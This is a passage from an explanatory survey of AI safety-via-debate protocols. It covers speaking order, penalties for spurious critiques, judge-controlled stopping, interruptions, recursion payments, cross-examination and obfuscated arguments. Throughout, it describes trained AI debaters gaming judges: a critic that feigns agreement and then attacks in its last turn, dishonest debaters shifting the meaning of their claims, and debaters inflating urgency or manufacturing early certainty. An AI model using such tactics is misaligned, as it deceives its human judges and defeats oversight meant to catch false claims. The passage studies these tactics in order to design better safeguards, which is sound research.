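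The strategy works because the critic's initial agreement makes the proposer use its only rebuttal before there is anything to rebut. If the critic had made its accusation in the second turn, the proposer could have answered it in the third. Agreeing first in effect reduced the four-turn debate back to a two-turn debate, with a single critique that nobody could answer. The turn limit therefore kept an honest proposer from defending a true claim, whereas the usual concern is that it will keep an honest critic from exposing a false one.

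The proposers kept improving even though the judge rejected many good solutions, which the training method can explain. For each question, it ran eight debates and compared each proposer's reward with the average of the eight. Suppose an accepted proposal gets a reward of 1 and a rejected one gets 0, and the judge accepts only one of the eight, which is correct. The average is 0.125, so the accepted proposal scores 0.875 above it and the others score 0.125 below it. The model learns to write more proposals like the accepted one, even if the judge wrongly rejected several correct proposals in the same group. Proposers can therefore improve under a harsh judge, provided it rejects wrong proposals more often than right ones. If the judge rejected all eight, every reward would equal the average and the proposer would learn nothing from that question.

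Wells and colleagues suggest that a dishonest critic and a failing judge might be acceptable if training is only meant to produce better proposals. Accepting them is risky on tasks without known answers. The researchers knew that proposals were still improving because they could check the mathematics. Without that check, a designer would see only that the judge rejected nearly everything, and could not tell whether its verdicts were still informative.

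The plotted results come from a single random seed, though the researchers saw the same behaviour with both judges. They also put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the comparison without a critic. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, who ran the most similar training experiments, observe that the Qwen model could already solve and check most of these problems before training. They think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its output to 768 tokens at a time. A debater with little mathematics left to learn may gain more from learning to persuade, so the back-stab strategy might develop more slowly on harder problems.

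### Speaking at the same time in the last round

Wells and colleagues blame the spurious critiques on their protocol, which rewards the critic for rejection and lets it speak last. One remedy they propose is for both sides to make their final statements simultaneously. The critic could not then read the proposer's closing defence and choose an accusation the defence doesn't cover, and the proposer would also speak at the end of the debate.

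This would not stop a back-stab by itself, because the critic could still agree in its first turn and attack in its closing statement. The proposer would have heard only agreement, so it would write its closing statement without knowing what to defend against. It could go over its solution again and hope to cover the step the critic attacks, but that uses words and may not address the accusation.

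In a comment on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, Ethan Elasky argues that simultaneous speeches give both sides the same information but may encourage both to save arguments for the end, and that one speech still comes last in the transcript. If closing statements are simultaneous, an honest critic also can't rebut a new false claim in the proposer's closing statement, as it could if it spoke last in a sequential debate.

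### Penalising spurious critiques

The other remedy Wells and colleagues suggest is a large penalty for the critic if the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. This addresses the critic's incentives more directly, but someone has to decide whether the proposer has succeeded. If the judge decides, the critic may be able to mislead it about the penalty as well as about the proposal.

Suppose a critic earns 1 point for a critique that stands, loses *P* points for one the judge declares spurious, and gets nothing for conceding. If the judge catches half of all bluffs, a bluff is worth 0.5 − 0.5*P* on average, so the critic does better to concede once *P* is above 1. If the judge also wrongly declares a fifth of sound critiques spurious, a sound critique is worth 0.8 − 0.2*P* on average, and the critic will stop making those too once *P* is above 4. A penalty between 1 and 4 would therefore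 discourage bluffs without discouraging sound critiques.

With a weaker judge, there may be no penalty that deters bluffs without also deterring sound critiques. If the judge catches a fifth of bluffs and condemns a fifth of sound critiques, the same penalty deters both. A penalty can help only when the judge is better than chance at telling real objections from invented ones, and the judges that most need this protection are the least likely to be.

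The penalty also affects the order of turns. A proposer can show that an accusation is spurious only after the critic has made it, so the proposer needs a turn after the critic's last one. But a proposer that speaks last might use that turn to dismiss a true critique as spurious. A critic that expects this will be less likely to attack, and the judge will accept more wrong answers.

A designer could instead reward the critic for admitting that a correct proposal is correct. Elasky notes that conceding makes little sense in the protocol of Wells and colleagues because the critic gets nothing for it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tried a related idea in preliminary runs, allowing debates to end in a draw. These runs did no better than training without a critic, and some did worse, although the researchers give few details.

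### Banning new arguments in rebuttals

*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, written by a former competitive debater, recommends borrowing the rules of American policy debate to address the problem of the critic that saved its attack for the end. In policy debate, two teams of two debate a proposal that the affirmative team supports and the negative team opposes, so their roles resemble those of a proposer and a critic. Each speaker gives a long opening speech, called a constructive, and a shorter rebuttal.

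| Order | Speech | Minutes in high school | Minutes in college |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First affirmative constructive | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | First negative constructive | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | Second affirmative constructive | 8 | 9 |
| 4 | Second negative constructive | 8 | 9 |
| 5 | First negative rebuttal | 5 | 6 |
| 6 | First affirmative rebuttal | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | Second negative rebuttal | 5 | 6 |
| 8 | Second affirmative rebuttal | 5 | 6 |

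After each constructive, a member of the other team questions the speaker for three minutes. In the last four speeches, the rebuttals, debaters may only continue arguments that somebody has already made, and judges know to ignore anything new. The affirmative team speaks before the negative team in the constructives and after it in the rebuttals, so it has both the first and the last speech. The usual justification is that the affirmative team has to prove its case.

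Because the order changes, the negative team speaks twice in a row, with only the questioning in between. In a high school debate, the affirmative team then has five minutes in its first rebuttal to answer 13 minutes of argument. Many debaters read at about 300 words a minute, so the team can have 1,500 words to answer 3,900. An AI debate that copied this order would need to give the proposer enough space at that point, or a critic could win by raising more objections than the proposer had room to answer.

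Elasky proposes a more flexible version of the ban for AI debates in ordinary text. Each side has to set out its whole case in its first speech. After that, every argument must either come from that speech or respond directly to something new from the other side. The designer can prompt or train the judge to enforce this.

The earlier debate about numbers divisible by 2 or 3 shows what such a rule would allow and exclude. The proposer's rebuttal claimed that the critic had removed 6 from the count, and the critic used its final turn to explain that 6 belongs in the count once. The rule would allow this explanation because it responds directly to the rebuttal. If the critic also claimed for the first time that there are 34 multiples of 3, the judge would have to disregard that claim. The rule would also restrict the back-stabbing critic. Because that critic had called the proposal correct,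 it would have no earlier argument to continue and could attack only something new in the proposer's rebuttal.

The rule is harder on an honest critic that misses a faulty step at first and notices it only while reading the rebuttal. If the rebuttal merely repeated the step, the judge would have to ignore the critic's objection as new, even though it was true. Training would also give the critic a reason to list every possible objection in its first turn, which conflicts with a tight word limit and could obscure the one that matters. Requiring a complete opening case also has the theoretical drawback discussed earlier, that the debate can no longer explore arguments too long to write down.

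For debates that explore such arguments one branch at a time, Elasky tentatively suggests requiring debaters to attack the sub-claim under discussion, not an earlier claim that led to it. He also mentions letting either side give up part of its reward for another round, so that a proposer could answer a last-minute accusation.

### Whether competitive rules survive pressure to win

Another commenter, David Africa, who has won a major parliamentary debating tournament and judged the final of another, is sceptical about borrowing from human competitions. He thinks these formats show more about how debate fails than about what it could achieve. He says competitors copy whatever judges reward, such as speaking very fast or misusing impressive phrases like "structural reasons", and he expects AI systems under strong training pressure to move even further from ordinary debate. He also objects that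 extra roles and rules make the two sides less alike, which could weaken the benefits of self-play and make the protocol harder to analyse.

Elasky, who competed in a related American format called Lincoln-Douglas debate, agrees. He says the most competitive formats have degenerated into games with hardly any rules beyond having two sides, fixed speech times and a topic announced in advance, and that debaters often avoid discussing even the topic.

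The post's author accepts that many arguments in policy debate are ridiculous but replies that this is to be expected of a game. Players in AI debates already exploit the rules, so rules that people have refined over decades against human players are a sensible place to look for ideas. The author wants to test a protocol with such rules against a simpler one, not to have AI debates produce verdicts like those of policy debate. Later in the discussion, the author concedes that there may be little more to learn from human formats and that AI debate may need to develop in its own direction.

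Elasky's list of surviving rules is a useful guide to which rules a designer can rely on. A timekeeper can enforce speech times and a speaking order without understanding the debate, and software can do the same for AI debaters. But deciding whether an argument is new requires interpretation. A critic could describe a new objection as a clarification of an old one, and a judge that accepts false claims about mathematics may accept that too. A separate model could instead check the final speech against the earlier ones. This should be easier than solving the problem, but a critic in training might learn to deceive that model as well.

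### Tests of the remedies

No published experiment appears to have tested simultaneous closing statements, a penalty for spurious critiques, or a ban on new arguments by training debaters with and without the rule while keeping everything else the same. Liu and colleagues told their debaters not to introduce new evidence in rebuttals, but they did this in every debate, so they had no comparison. Their debaters were also untrained and had no reward for breaking the rule.

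Kenton, Janzer and colleagues ran the closest test, adding a rebuttal that moved the last word from the critic to the proposer. The rebuttal helped only with the weakened judge, so the last word may matter more when a judge cannot check claims itself, which fits the results of Wells and colleagues. But the rebuttal also added a turn and more text, so the improvement may have had little to do with who spoke last. Moving the last word also did not stop its misuse, since the proposer sometimes filled its final turn with accusations against the critic.

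A designer could separate these effects by giving every debate the same number of turns and words and varying only the rule for the last round. The main risk is that the judge will reject right answers if the critic speaks last, or accept wrong ones if the proposer does. Designers need to measure these two error rates separately throughout training, because Wells and colleagues saw proposals improve while false rejections were rising.

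It also helps to record whether the critic agrees with the proposal in each of its turns. Some changes of position are legitimate, because a rebuttal can expose an error the critic had missed. On problems with known answers, the designer can count how often the critic accepts a correct proposal and then attacks it in the final turn. If that number grows during training, the critic is learning to exploit speaking last.

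## Letting a judge or moderator control the floor

Under a fixed schedule, the designer sets every turn before the debate begins. An honest critic therefore can't lose a turn, but it also can't get an extra one when the last speech contains a new falsehood. The alternatives are to let the judge ask questions and decide when to stop, let speakers interrupt each other, or let them give something up in exchange for another round.

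| Method | What ends the debate | How a critic gets another turn | How it can lose a turn it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | The agreed number of turns | It cannot | The schedule runs out |
| Judge in control | The judge's decision | The judge asks for another round | The judge stops too early |
| Interruption | A shared limit on text | It claims that its point is urgent | Another speaker cuts in or uses up the text |
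| Payment | Neither debater will pay | It gives up some of its reward | The price is higher than the likely gain |

### Human judges who question the debaters

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi, et al., 2023) gave human judges control of the floor. People also served as the debaters, standing in for AI systems more capable than those of 2023. The 19 participants both debated and judged. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, and six belonged to the research team.

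Each debate was about a difficult question on a science-fiction story, on average 27,700 characters long. Both debaters could read the story, and one defended the right answer while the other defended a wrong one. The judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted. A debate had four steps:

1. The judge read the question, gave a probability for each answer and added any first thoughts.
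2. Both debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's.
3. The judge wrote up to 750 characters of questions or comments, updated the probabilities, and either ended the debate or continued it.
4. If the debate continued, one debater replied and then the other, and the judge took another turn.

A debater's turn could have up to 750 characters, of which 250 could be quotations. The software highlighted genuine quotations, so the judge knew they were word for word. It also held back each speech until both debaters were ready, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write and the delay could have given them away. Both the honest and the dishonest debater could see the judge's probabilities and comments, so each could tell which point still needed work.

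In consultancy, the judge had the same powers. The consultant defended the wrong answer half the time and had twice as much space per turn as a debater, so a consultancy round could contain as much argument as a debate round.

The researchers scored judges with the formula

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The best possible score is 0. Before the charge for continuing, a judge who gave the right answer 90 per cent scored −0.15, and one who gave it 10 per cent scored −3.32. With this formula, judges get the best average score by reporting exactly what they believe.

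Debates were penalized for length because the debaters would eventually have quoted the whole story, and the judge could then have ignored their arguments. The penalty did not apply to the debaters' scores, which depended only on the probability the judge gave their answer, because it would have given a debater who expected to lose a reason to lose quickly.

Michael and colleagues also tested GPT-4 as a debater and as a consultant, with human judges throughout.

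| | Human debate | Human consultancy | GPT-4 debate | GPT-4 consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Judge's accuracy | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Judge's average score | −0.89 | −1.24 | −1.20 | −1.16 |

Human debates were 68 per cent as long as human consultancies and used 61 per cent as much quoted evidence. A judge who gave each answer 50 per cent at the start and stopped would have scored −1, which is better than judges scored in the other three formats. Those judges were right far more often than chance, but they lost points for using many rounds and for sometimes being confidently wrong.

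Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40 per cent of the time. As a consultant, GPT-4 was much worse at deception. Its judges were right 87 per cent of the time when it defended a wrong answer and only 74 per cent when it defended the right one, perhaps because its lies were clumsy and easy to recognise. As a debater, it often reused quotations. These results are weak evidence about current models, which argue far better than GPT-4 did.

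The comparison between human debate and consultancy was imperfectly controlled because Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but developed consultancy only in June, and the group of participants changed in between. Judges could end the session in all four formats, so the experiment shows the value of an opponent but not whether judges do better with control of the floor than with a fixed schedule. Khan and colleagues later let judges ask questions in some debates but not others, and found that this did not help human judges.

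### Why the judges made mistakes

Michael and colleagues read every human debate that the judge got wrong and recorded the causes, often more than one per debate. Their percentages imply 24 such debates. In 46 per cent of them, the honest debater failed to present important evidence when it was needed, and in 38 per cent the judge missed a clear argument that the honest debater had made.

Judges ended the debate too early in eight of the 24 cases they got wrong. In six, they stopped after the opening statements, before either debater could rebut the other. In the other two, they changed their minds and stopped at once, so nobody could respond to their new reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait at least one more round in both situations, or giving them a stronger incentive to be right. If the extra round had corrected all eight verdicts and changed no correct ones, accuracy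 would have risen from 84 to about 90 per cent.

The judge's questions were a weaker safeguard in consultancy, where there was no opposing debater to quote the evidence that a dishonest consultant was hiding. In 52 per cent of the consultancies that the judge got wrong, the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Careful questioning sometimes succeeded, but the judge had to guess what was being hidden.

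### When it is worth ending a debate

The scoring formula deducts 0.05 points for each round, so a judge with accurate probabilities should continue only if the next round is likely to remove more than 0.05 bits of uncertainty. Uncertainty between two answers is 1 bit at 50–50 and falls to 0 when the judge is certain.

Suppose a judge thinks one answer is 90 per cent likely to be right. The opposing debater can produce a decisive rebuttal only if that answer is wrong, and then has an even chance of doing so in the next round. Stopping now gives the judge an average score of −0.47. If the judge continues, the rebuttal arrives 5 per cent of the time and the judge scores 0. The rest of the time, the judge's confidence rises to about 95 per cent and the average score is −0.30. Continuing therefore averages −0.28, or −0.33 after the 0.05 charge for the extra round, which is still better than stopping.

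A judge who is already 99 per cent sure should stop, because stopping gives an average score of −0.08, while continuing gives −0.10 after the charge for another round. Above about 99.4 per cent, stopping is best even if another round would certainly reveal the truth.

This rule can cut off a needed rebuttal. Even if the judge's 99 per cent confidence is accurate, the judge is wrong in one debate out of 100, and in half of those the next round would have corrected the mistake. Stopping there saves time but leaves those mistakes uncorrected. A designer who worries more about false acceptances can lower the penalty for each extra round. At 0.01 points per round, the same judge should let the debate continue.

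Overconfidence makes the loss much larger. In the human debates, judges who were at least 95 per cent sure were right only 88 per cent of the time. If judges who say 99 per cent are really right 90 per cent of the time, one more round would raise their average score by about 0.24 points, even after deducting the charge. They would stop anyway, because they would expect the round to gain them less than the charge. Lowering the charge helps only if they still think the rebuttal might matter, so guaranteeing the losing side a reply is safer than relying on the judge's confidence.

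Training could make this worse. If a debater wins as soon as the judge feels certain, training rewards it for creating that certainty in its opening statement, before the opponent can respond. Michael and colleagues' debaters had only a few months to discover such tactics, and the researchers acknowledge that stronger dishonest strategies may exist.

### Debates that may end undecided

Researchers at Anthropic and New York University planned to give a human judge similar control over debates between AI models. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) described the plan as human-moderated debate. The judge and two AI debaters would have an ordinary conversation about a question with two possible answers. The debaters would support factual claims with evidence the judge could check, such as scientific papers or code to run.

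The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* explains that the designers would not prescribe a structure for the conversation. The debaters would learn what convinces the judge from rewards based on the judge's final confidence. If the judge was 75 per cent sure of answer A, the debater defending A would get a small reward and its opponent a small penalty. The judge would practise on questions with known answers and learn which habits of debate lead to accurate verdicts. It would also consider the whole argument instead of ruling on one disputed point.

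A judge who had not heard a complete case for either answer could leave the debate undecided. In Bowman's example, debater A is clear and cooperative and answers all of B's points, but the judge stays at 50–50 because A has not fully shown that its answer must be right. Bowman preferred to leave some questions undecided so that the verdicts judges did reach would be reliable.

Letting the judge leave a debate undecided makes an honest critic's job easier. To stop a false claim from being accepted, the critic only has to show that the proposer's case is incomplete, which may take fewer words than proving the opposite. The update presents undecided debates as a partial answer to obfuscated arguments, because a critic who can't find the flaw may still persuade the judge to withhold a verdict.

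A dishonest critic has the same option. If it can raise enough doubt about a correct answer to keep the judge at 50–50, it avoids the penalty. Barnes and colleagues had already worried that dishonest debaters might delay or confuse a debate to force a draw. A designer who allows undecided debates therefore needs to count them separately for right and wrong answers. If debates about right answers end undecided as often as debates about wrong ones, the critic is blocking verdicts whether or not it has a good objection.

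Letting the participants set the structure has also worked poorly. In 2019, Barnes and colleagues tried free-form debates with able, motivated judges who spent about an hour on each debate and could question the debaters. The results were still unreliable, partly because dishonest debaters steered the discussion away from the weak parts of their arguments. The Anthropic plan relied on much more training for both judges and debaters, but Bowman was unsure whether training would remove every blind spot in human judgement. He said that even after months of practice in the human debates, judges had confidently chosen the wrong answer on 6 or 7 per cent of questions.

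Earlier attempts at Anthropic had failed because the models did not engage with their opponents, so each debater in the 2023 update's experiments wrote a single argument without seeing the other side's. The debaters and the judge were all based on Claude 2. During training, the judge's accuracy on 500 story questions rose from 73.1 to 77.7 per cent, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67 per cent. This shows that training on opposing arguments can help a model judge. However, neither the judge nor the debaters could ask for another turn, so the experiments did not test a moderator's control.

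### Interrupting a false claim

A judge usually has to wait for a speech to finish, and by then several paragraphs may rest on one false premise. In *Interruptible Multi-Agent Debate*, Kimura, Fukuda and colleagues (2026) let listeners interrupt after any sentence. They studied three cooperating AI agents that discussed a question and decided the answer by majority vote, with no separate judge and no critic trying to win.

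The agent with the floor prepares a whole speech, but the others see only one sentence at a time. After each sentence, every listener decides whether to keep listening or interrupt, and rates how urgently it wants to speak from 0 to 9. The agent with the most urgent request gets the floor, and the system deletes the unread part of the interrupted speech. If nobody wants to speak, the agents take a silent turn to reconsider. The discussion ends when the three agents have published a combined 500 tokens.

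The researchers used 1,000 multiple-choice questions and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. They fixed the agents' starting answers so that some were right and some wrong, and compared the design with two others. In one, the agents gave complete speeches in a fixed order. In the other, the agent with the most urgent request spoke next, but nobody could interrupt.

| Starting answers | Fixed order | Urgent requests, no interruptions | Urgent requests with interruptions |
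|---|---|---|---|
| Two wrong, one right | 37.2% | 43.7% | 49.5% |
| One wrong, two right | 68.7% | 73.8% | 79.2% |

The comparison with the fixed order exaggerates the benefit of interrupting, because agents with wrong answers always spoke first in that order. Interruptions and sentence-by-sentence disclosure added 5.8 and 5.4 percentage points over urgent requests alone. When two agents started with the right answer, an immediate vote would have been correct every time. Discussion lowered accuracy in that case, and interruptions only made the drop smaller.

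When two agents started out wrong, interruptions corrected listeners about twice as often as they misled them. Of 533 interruptions, 15.2 per cent moved at least one listener from a wrong answer to the right one, and 7.1 per cent did the reverse. Early on, agents with the right answer usually interrupted more successfully than those with a wrong answer, but after 300 to 349 tokens this reversed. Kimura and colleagues suggest that late interruptions may unsettle a group that has little text left in which to recover.

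A debater trained to win would have no reason to report its urgency honestly. It could claim the highest level after every sentence and cut its opponent off. An honest critic would probably be at the greatest disadvantage, because refuting a claim often takes more sentences than making it. In the earlier debate about numbers divisible by 2 or 3, the critic's last reply stated that six should be counted once, then gave a small calculation that the judge could check. If the proposer had interrupted after the first sentence, the judge would have seen the claim without the calculation. A competitive version would need to limit or penalize interruptions, and it should probably restore the interrupted text afterwards instead of deleting it.

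### Silencing the lowest-ranked speaker

A moderator can also take turns away from speakers whose contributions seem poor. *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (Zargari Marandi, 2026) tested a controller that did this with three cooperating AI agents. The agents estimated how world events would affect US inflation, and again no critic argued before a judge.

Each discussion lasted two rounds. After the first, a separate model scored the agents' responses from 1 to 5. The controller silenced the lowest-ranked agent in the second round and tended to let the others speak in order of their scores. Zargari Marandi ran 20 events five times each under this protocol and three others.

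The main measure was consensus formation, which is 1 minus the ratio of the final forecasts' variance to the first forecasts' variance. It is 0 if the agents disagree as much as before and 1 if they end with identical forecasts. The controller raised it to 0.647, compared with 0.359 for the same protocol without ranking and silencing. It was 0.434 when agents could read each other's responses within the same round and 0.325 when they never saw them.

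Agreement can increase without accuracy improving, and Zargari Marandi did not measure accuracy. Suppose three agents forecast effects of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 percentage points, and the controller silences the third. If the final variance covers only the agents that still speak, consensus formation is above 0.97 even though no agent has changed its forecast. The silenced forecast might have been the most accurate.

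In AI debate, an honest critic of a false claim often prevents agreement, so a controller that rewards agreement could remove the speaker the judge most needs to hear. Whether a quality score avoids this depends on the model that gives it. Before the experiment, Zargari Marandi tested the scoring model on five pairs of comments, and in every pair it preferred the relevant comment to the irrelevant one, such as a remark about holiday photographs. The check did not test whether the model could tell a correct objection from a plausible wrong one, and a model that could do that reliably would already be a good judge.

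### Paying for another round

Debaters can also control the length of a debate themselves by making what *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) calls a recursion payment.

Control of the floor by a judge or moderator was introduced for debates in which each round focuses on one disputed claim from the previous round and the last round decides the winner. If a coin toss decides which debater picks the next claim, a dishonest debater can return to the same question whenever it wins the toss, and the debate may never reach a claim the judge can check.

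With recursion payments, each debater says after each round whether it will give up a small part of its score to choose the next claim. If only one is willing, it loses that part of its score and chooses. If both are willing, one is picked at random. If neither is, the debate ends.

A debater with a sound argument has to pay only a few times before the debate reaches a claim the judge can verify, while a debater with a circular argument would have to keep paying without ever reaching one. The second debater's opponent can state the correct answer and decline to pay, which leaves the judge with a claim that nobody has supported.

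A small fixed penalty for each exchange can keep an honest critic from exposing a flaw deep inside an argument. In the debate about the false total of 1,024 numbers, an honest critic needed seven exchanges. Suppose a win is worth 1 point, and the critic has an even chance of winning if it stops now but would certainly win after seven exchanges. If it loses 0.05 points for each exchange, it ends up with 0.65 points, more than the 0.5 it can expect from stopping. At 0.10 points per exchange, it would end up with only 0.3, so it would stop and the false total might stand.

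A critic that cannot locate the flaw gains almost nothing from making a recursion payment, because it can only guess which half of the argument to follow. Barnes and Christiano found that people could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they studied, and that their improved rules, including recursion payments, did not solve the problem.

As Elasky suggests, payments could also help a proposer facing a critic that saves its accusation for the last turn. If the accusation lowered a correct proposal's chance of acceptance to 10 per cent and a reply would restore it to 80 per cent, the proposer would willingly pay 0.05 points to reply. But the critic could then pay to respond, and if the judge tends to believe whoever spoke last, both would keep paying without settling anything. A cap on the number of payments would end the exchange, but one side would again have a last word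 that the other couldn't answer. Payments therefore work best with a judge who becomes harder to sway as evidence accumulates. Barnes and Christiano describe the rule but don't compare debates with and without it, so its practical value is unknown.

### Testing a judge's decision to stop

None of these studies varies a moderator's control over an honest critic's turns while keeping the debaters, questions and judges the same. The closest evidence is the eight mistaken verdicts that Michael and colleagues attribute to ending the debate too early. They did not continue those debates to see whether a rebuttal would have changed the judge's mind.

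A designer could test the effect of letting judges end a debate early by asking them to record when they would stop and what verdict they would give, then having them hear one more reply from the side they were about to rule against. The designer would count how many wrong verdicts the reply corrects, to learn how often stopping early cuts off a needed rebuttal, and how many right verdicts it reverses, to learn how often the extra turn lets a dishonest debater avoid losing. The debaters must not know which turn is extra, or they could save their strongest accusation for it.

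## Preventing evasion when a debater is questioned

A critic can have enough turns and words and still fail to expose a false claim. Its opponent may change the claim's meaning whenever the critic attacks it, or the argument may contain an error that the critic cannot find. Both problems appeared when human debaters at OpenAI argued about physics puzzles. Better rules for questioning an opponent can deal with shifting meanings, but they do little about an error that neither debater can find.

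### Changing the meaning of a claim

In the earliest of these debates, which had no fixed structure, dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or said they were too vague to answer. One honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if an iceberg's density varied. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant, then asked another question. Judges struggled to keep track of which questions were unanswered.

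Barnes and colleagues responded by making debaters state separate claims and devote each round to one of them. Dishonest debaters could then exploit ambiguous terms. Suppose a proposer argues that X is true and that X implies Y, but X has two meanings, one that is true but does not imply Y and another that implies Y but is false. The proposer can defend either half of the argument by choosing the meaning that makes that half true.

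In one puzzle, an iceberg with a large air bubble floats in a full tub of water. The proposer says that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the tub overflows. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 litres of ice and 10 litres of air are below the waterline at first, and 90 litres of ice are below it after the air escapes. The ice alone now displaces 10 litres more, but the iceberg as a whole displaces 90 litres both times, so the water level does not change.

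An honest critic might first object that the displacement has not increased. "Ninety litres of ice are under water now," the proposer replies, "and only eighty were before." The critic then asks why that would make the tub overflow. "If an iceberg pushes aside more water than it used to," the proposer answers, "the water has to go somewhere." Each reply is true, but the first relies on a sense of "displacement" that counts only the ice, and the second on one that counts the ice and air together. A judge who considers the replies one at a time will find nothing wrong, even though the critic has challenged both halves of the argument.

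To win, the critic has to present both replies and explain why they are inconsistent. Barnes and colleagues found that this worked only some of the time, even with a concept as simple as volume. The judge cannot rule against every debater who writes something ambiguous, because honest debaters do so too.

### Why an ordinary follow-up question is not enough

If a word has only two possible meanings, the critic can ask which one the proposer intends before deciding what to attack. If the critic attacks first, the proposer knows which half of its argument is being challenged and can choose its answer to protect that half.

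Asking early becomes impractical when a term has many possible meanings. "The displacement due to the iceberg" may or may not include displaced air. It may refer to the ice below the waterline or to the water that the iceberg's weight pushes aside, and "weight" has two slightly different meanings because air also supports the iceberg. Every question and answer lengthens the transcript the judge has to read, and the answers can contain new ambiguities. If the debate runs out of space before the critic has settled every relevant meaning, the proposer can still choose among the remaining ones when the critic attacks.

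### Questioning an earlier copy of the opponent

Barnes and colleagues let the critic question a copy of its opponent that knows nothing of the later debate. They call this cross-examination, and under their rules it has five steps:

1. The critic picks something the opponent wrote earlier and asks a question about it in at most 200 characters.
2. The system recreates the opponent as it was immediately after writing that text.
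3. The copy answers in at most 200 characters, without knowing which claim the critic later attacked or why it is asking.
4. The critic may put the same question to other copies, perhaps ten in all. The judge doesn't see these exchanges.
5. The critic uses the answers to plan its attack, and can show the judge one question and answer in place of an argument.

In the iceberg debate, the critic would ask whether "displacement" includes the air. If the copies consistently say it means only the ice, the critic attacks the conclusion that the tub overflows. If they consistently include the air, the critic attacks the claim that displacement increases. Either way, the proposer is held to the meaning it gave before it knew which claim the critic would attack.

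If the copies disagree, the critic can show the judge the contradiction. Suppose each copy independently has a 60 per cent chance of saying "ice only" and a 40 per cent chance of saying "ice and air". If ten copies are asked, both answers will appear more than 99 per cent of the time. A proposer can avoid contradictions by refusing to commit, for example by having every copy say that the question is badly framed. If the proposer later relies on the point, the critic can show the judge that refusal.

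A designer can easily copy a language model in this way by running the same model on the transcript up to the relevant statement, along with any private notes the model had made by then. Human debaters can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues suggest teams of two, in which one member waits outside the room. If the critic suspects that an opponent has changed its meaning, the opponent's partner comes in, sees only the earlier part of the debate, and answers the same question. The critic's partner then sees both answers and guesses which one came from the person who had been outside. If the guess is right, the critic's team wins.

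The researchers had not tested the team version, and a commenter found a weakness in it. A random guess is right half the time, so any team with less than a 50 per cent chance of persuading the judge would gain by challenging, even if a wrong guess lost the debate. Barnes and colleagues call cross-examination promising in several practical examples but do not give success rates. In the theoretical model, it lets debate settle harder questions.

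Some misleading arguments consist of unambiguous, true claims that together suggest a false conclusion. A critic that has to pick one claim to dispute cannot win against them. Barnes and Christiano deal with this by adding a further question to each round about which overall answer the claims in that round support. The critic can make that question the subject of the next round.

### Using cross-examination against an honest debater

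Honest debaters can also contradict themselves. Suppose an honest proposer answers a question as it intended 95 per cent of the time and gives a careless answer the other 5 per cent. A dishonest critic that questions ten copies of the proposer has a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one careless answer, and the rules let the critic choose which answer to show. Questioning copies can therefore make an honest debater look unreliable, even though it also helps expose dishonest ones.

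A designer could reduce this risk by showing the judge how all ten copies answered. The judge could then distinguish one stray answer from a six-to-four split. This takes little extra space if the answers are short, but someone still has to decide which answers match. One commenter gives the example of two copies that answer "dog" and "canine", which a simple word comparison would count as a contradiction.

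Another danger is a question so obscure that honest copies are likely to disagree about it. A commenter raised this problem with a version of the rules in which a single contradiction would decide the debate, and compared such questions to whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. Contradictions should count only if they affect the claim in dispute, which the critic can show by explaining how the argument would fail under each answer. This is easy in the iceberg debate, because the displacement claim is false under one meaning and doesn't support the conclusion about the overflow under the other.

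When both debaters are copies of one model, a dishonest debater benefits from giving answers that its own copies can match but its opponent cannot predict. Barnes and colleagues suspect that this game has no stable solution, so during training the debaters might keep changing tactics instead of settling into honest play.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Cross-examination works when the opponent is hiding something specific. In an obfuscated argument, neither debater knows where the flaw is, so even consistent answers from copies of the opponent may not help the critic.

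Barnes ran into this while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. She was confident that, without friction, both would squirt equally far, because otherwise you could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and would therefore squirt farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't identify the faulty step.

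The method for constructing such arguments is general. To defend a false claim F, the proposer picks a statement A that seems equally likely to be true or false, then claims both that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is wrong. If A is true, it cannot imply something false, and if A is false, the first claim is wrong. The proposer can defend each claim in the same way, producing four claims, exactly one of them false. After ten rounds, there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false. Barnes and Christiano used the same approach in ordinary language for their physics examples.

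Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and exactly one is false, but neither debater has any idea which. A critic who challenges one step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the error. Challenging ten different steps raises the chance to 1 in 100, and the critic would need to challenge 500 for an even chance. When a challenge fails, the judge sees a sound step and a critic who insists there must be a mistake somewhere, which is also what the judge would see if a dishonest critic attacked a completely sound argument.

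The judge can't simply reject long arguments that the critic claims are flawed, because honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. Barnes and Christiano expanded less than half of two honest arguments about the physics puzzles and had around 30 claims in each. On the final claim the debaters disagreed about most, one put the probability at roughly 100 per cent and the other at 96 per cent. To side with the honest debater, the judge would often have needed to be at least 99 per cent sure of a claim, which the researchers consider unreasonable to expect.

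### Why longer turns do not solve this

If a critic cannot locate the error, a longer turn only lets it explain in more detail why the conclusion must be wrong, as Barnes could with the perpetual motion machine. The judge must then compare two long arguments as a whole, which debate was supposed to avoid by reducing the dispute to one small claim.

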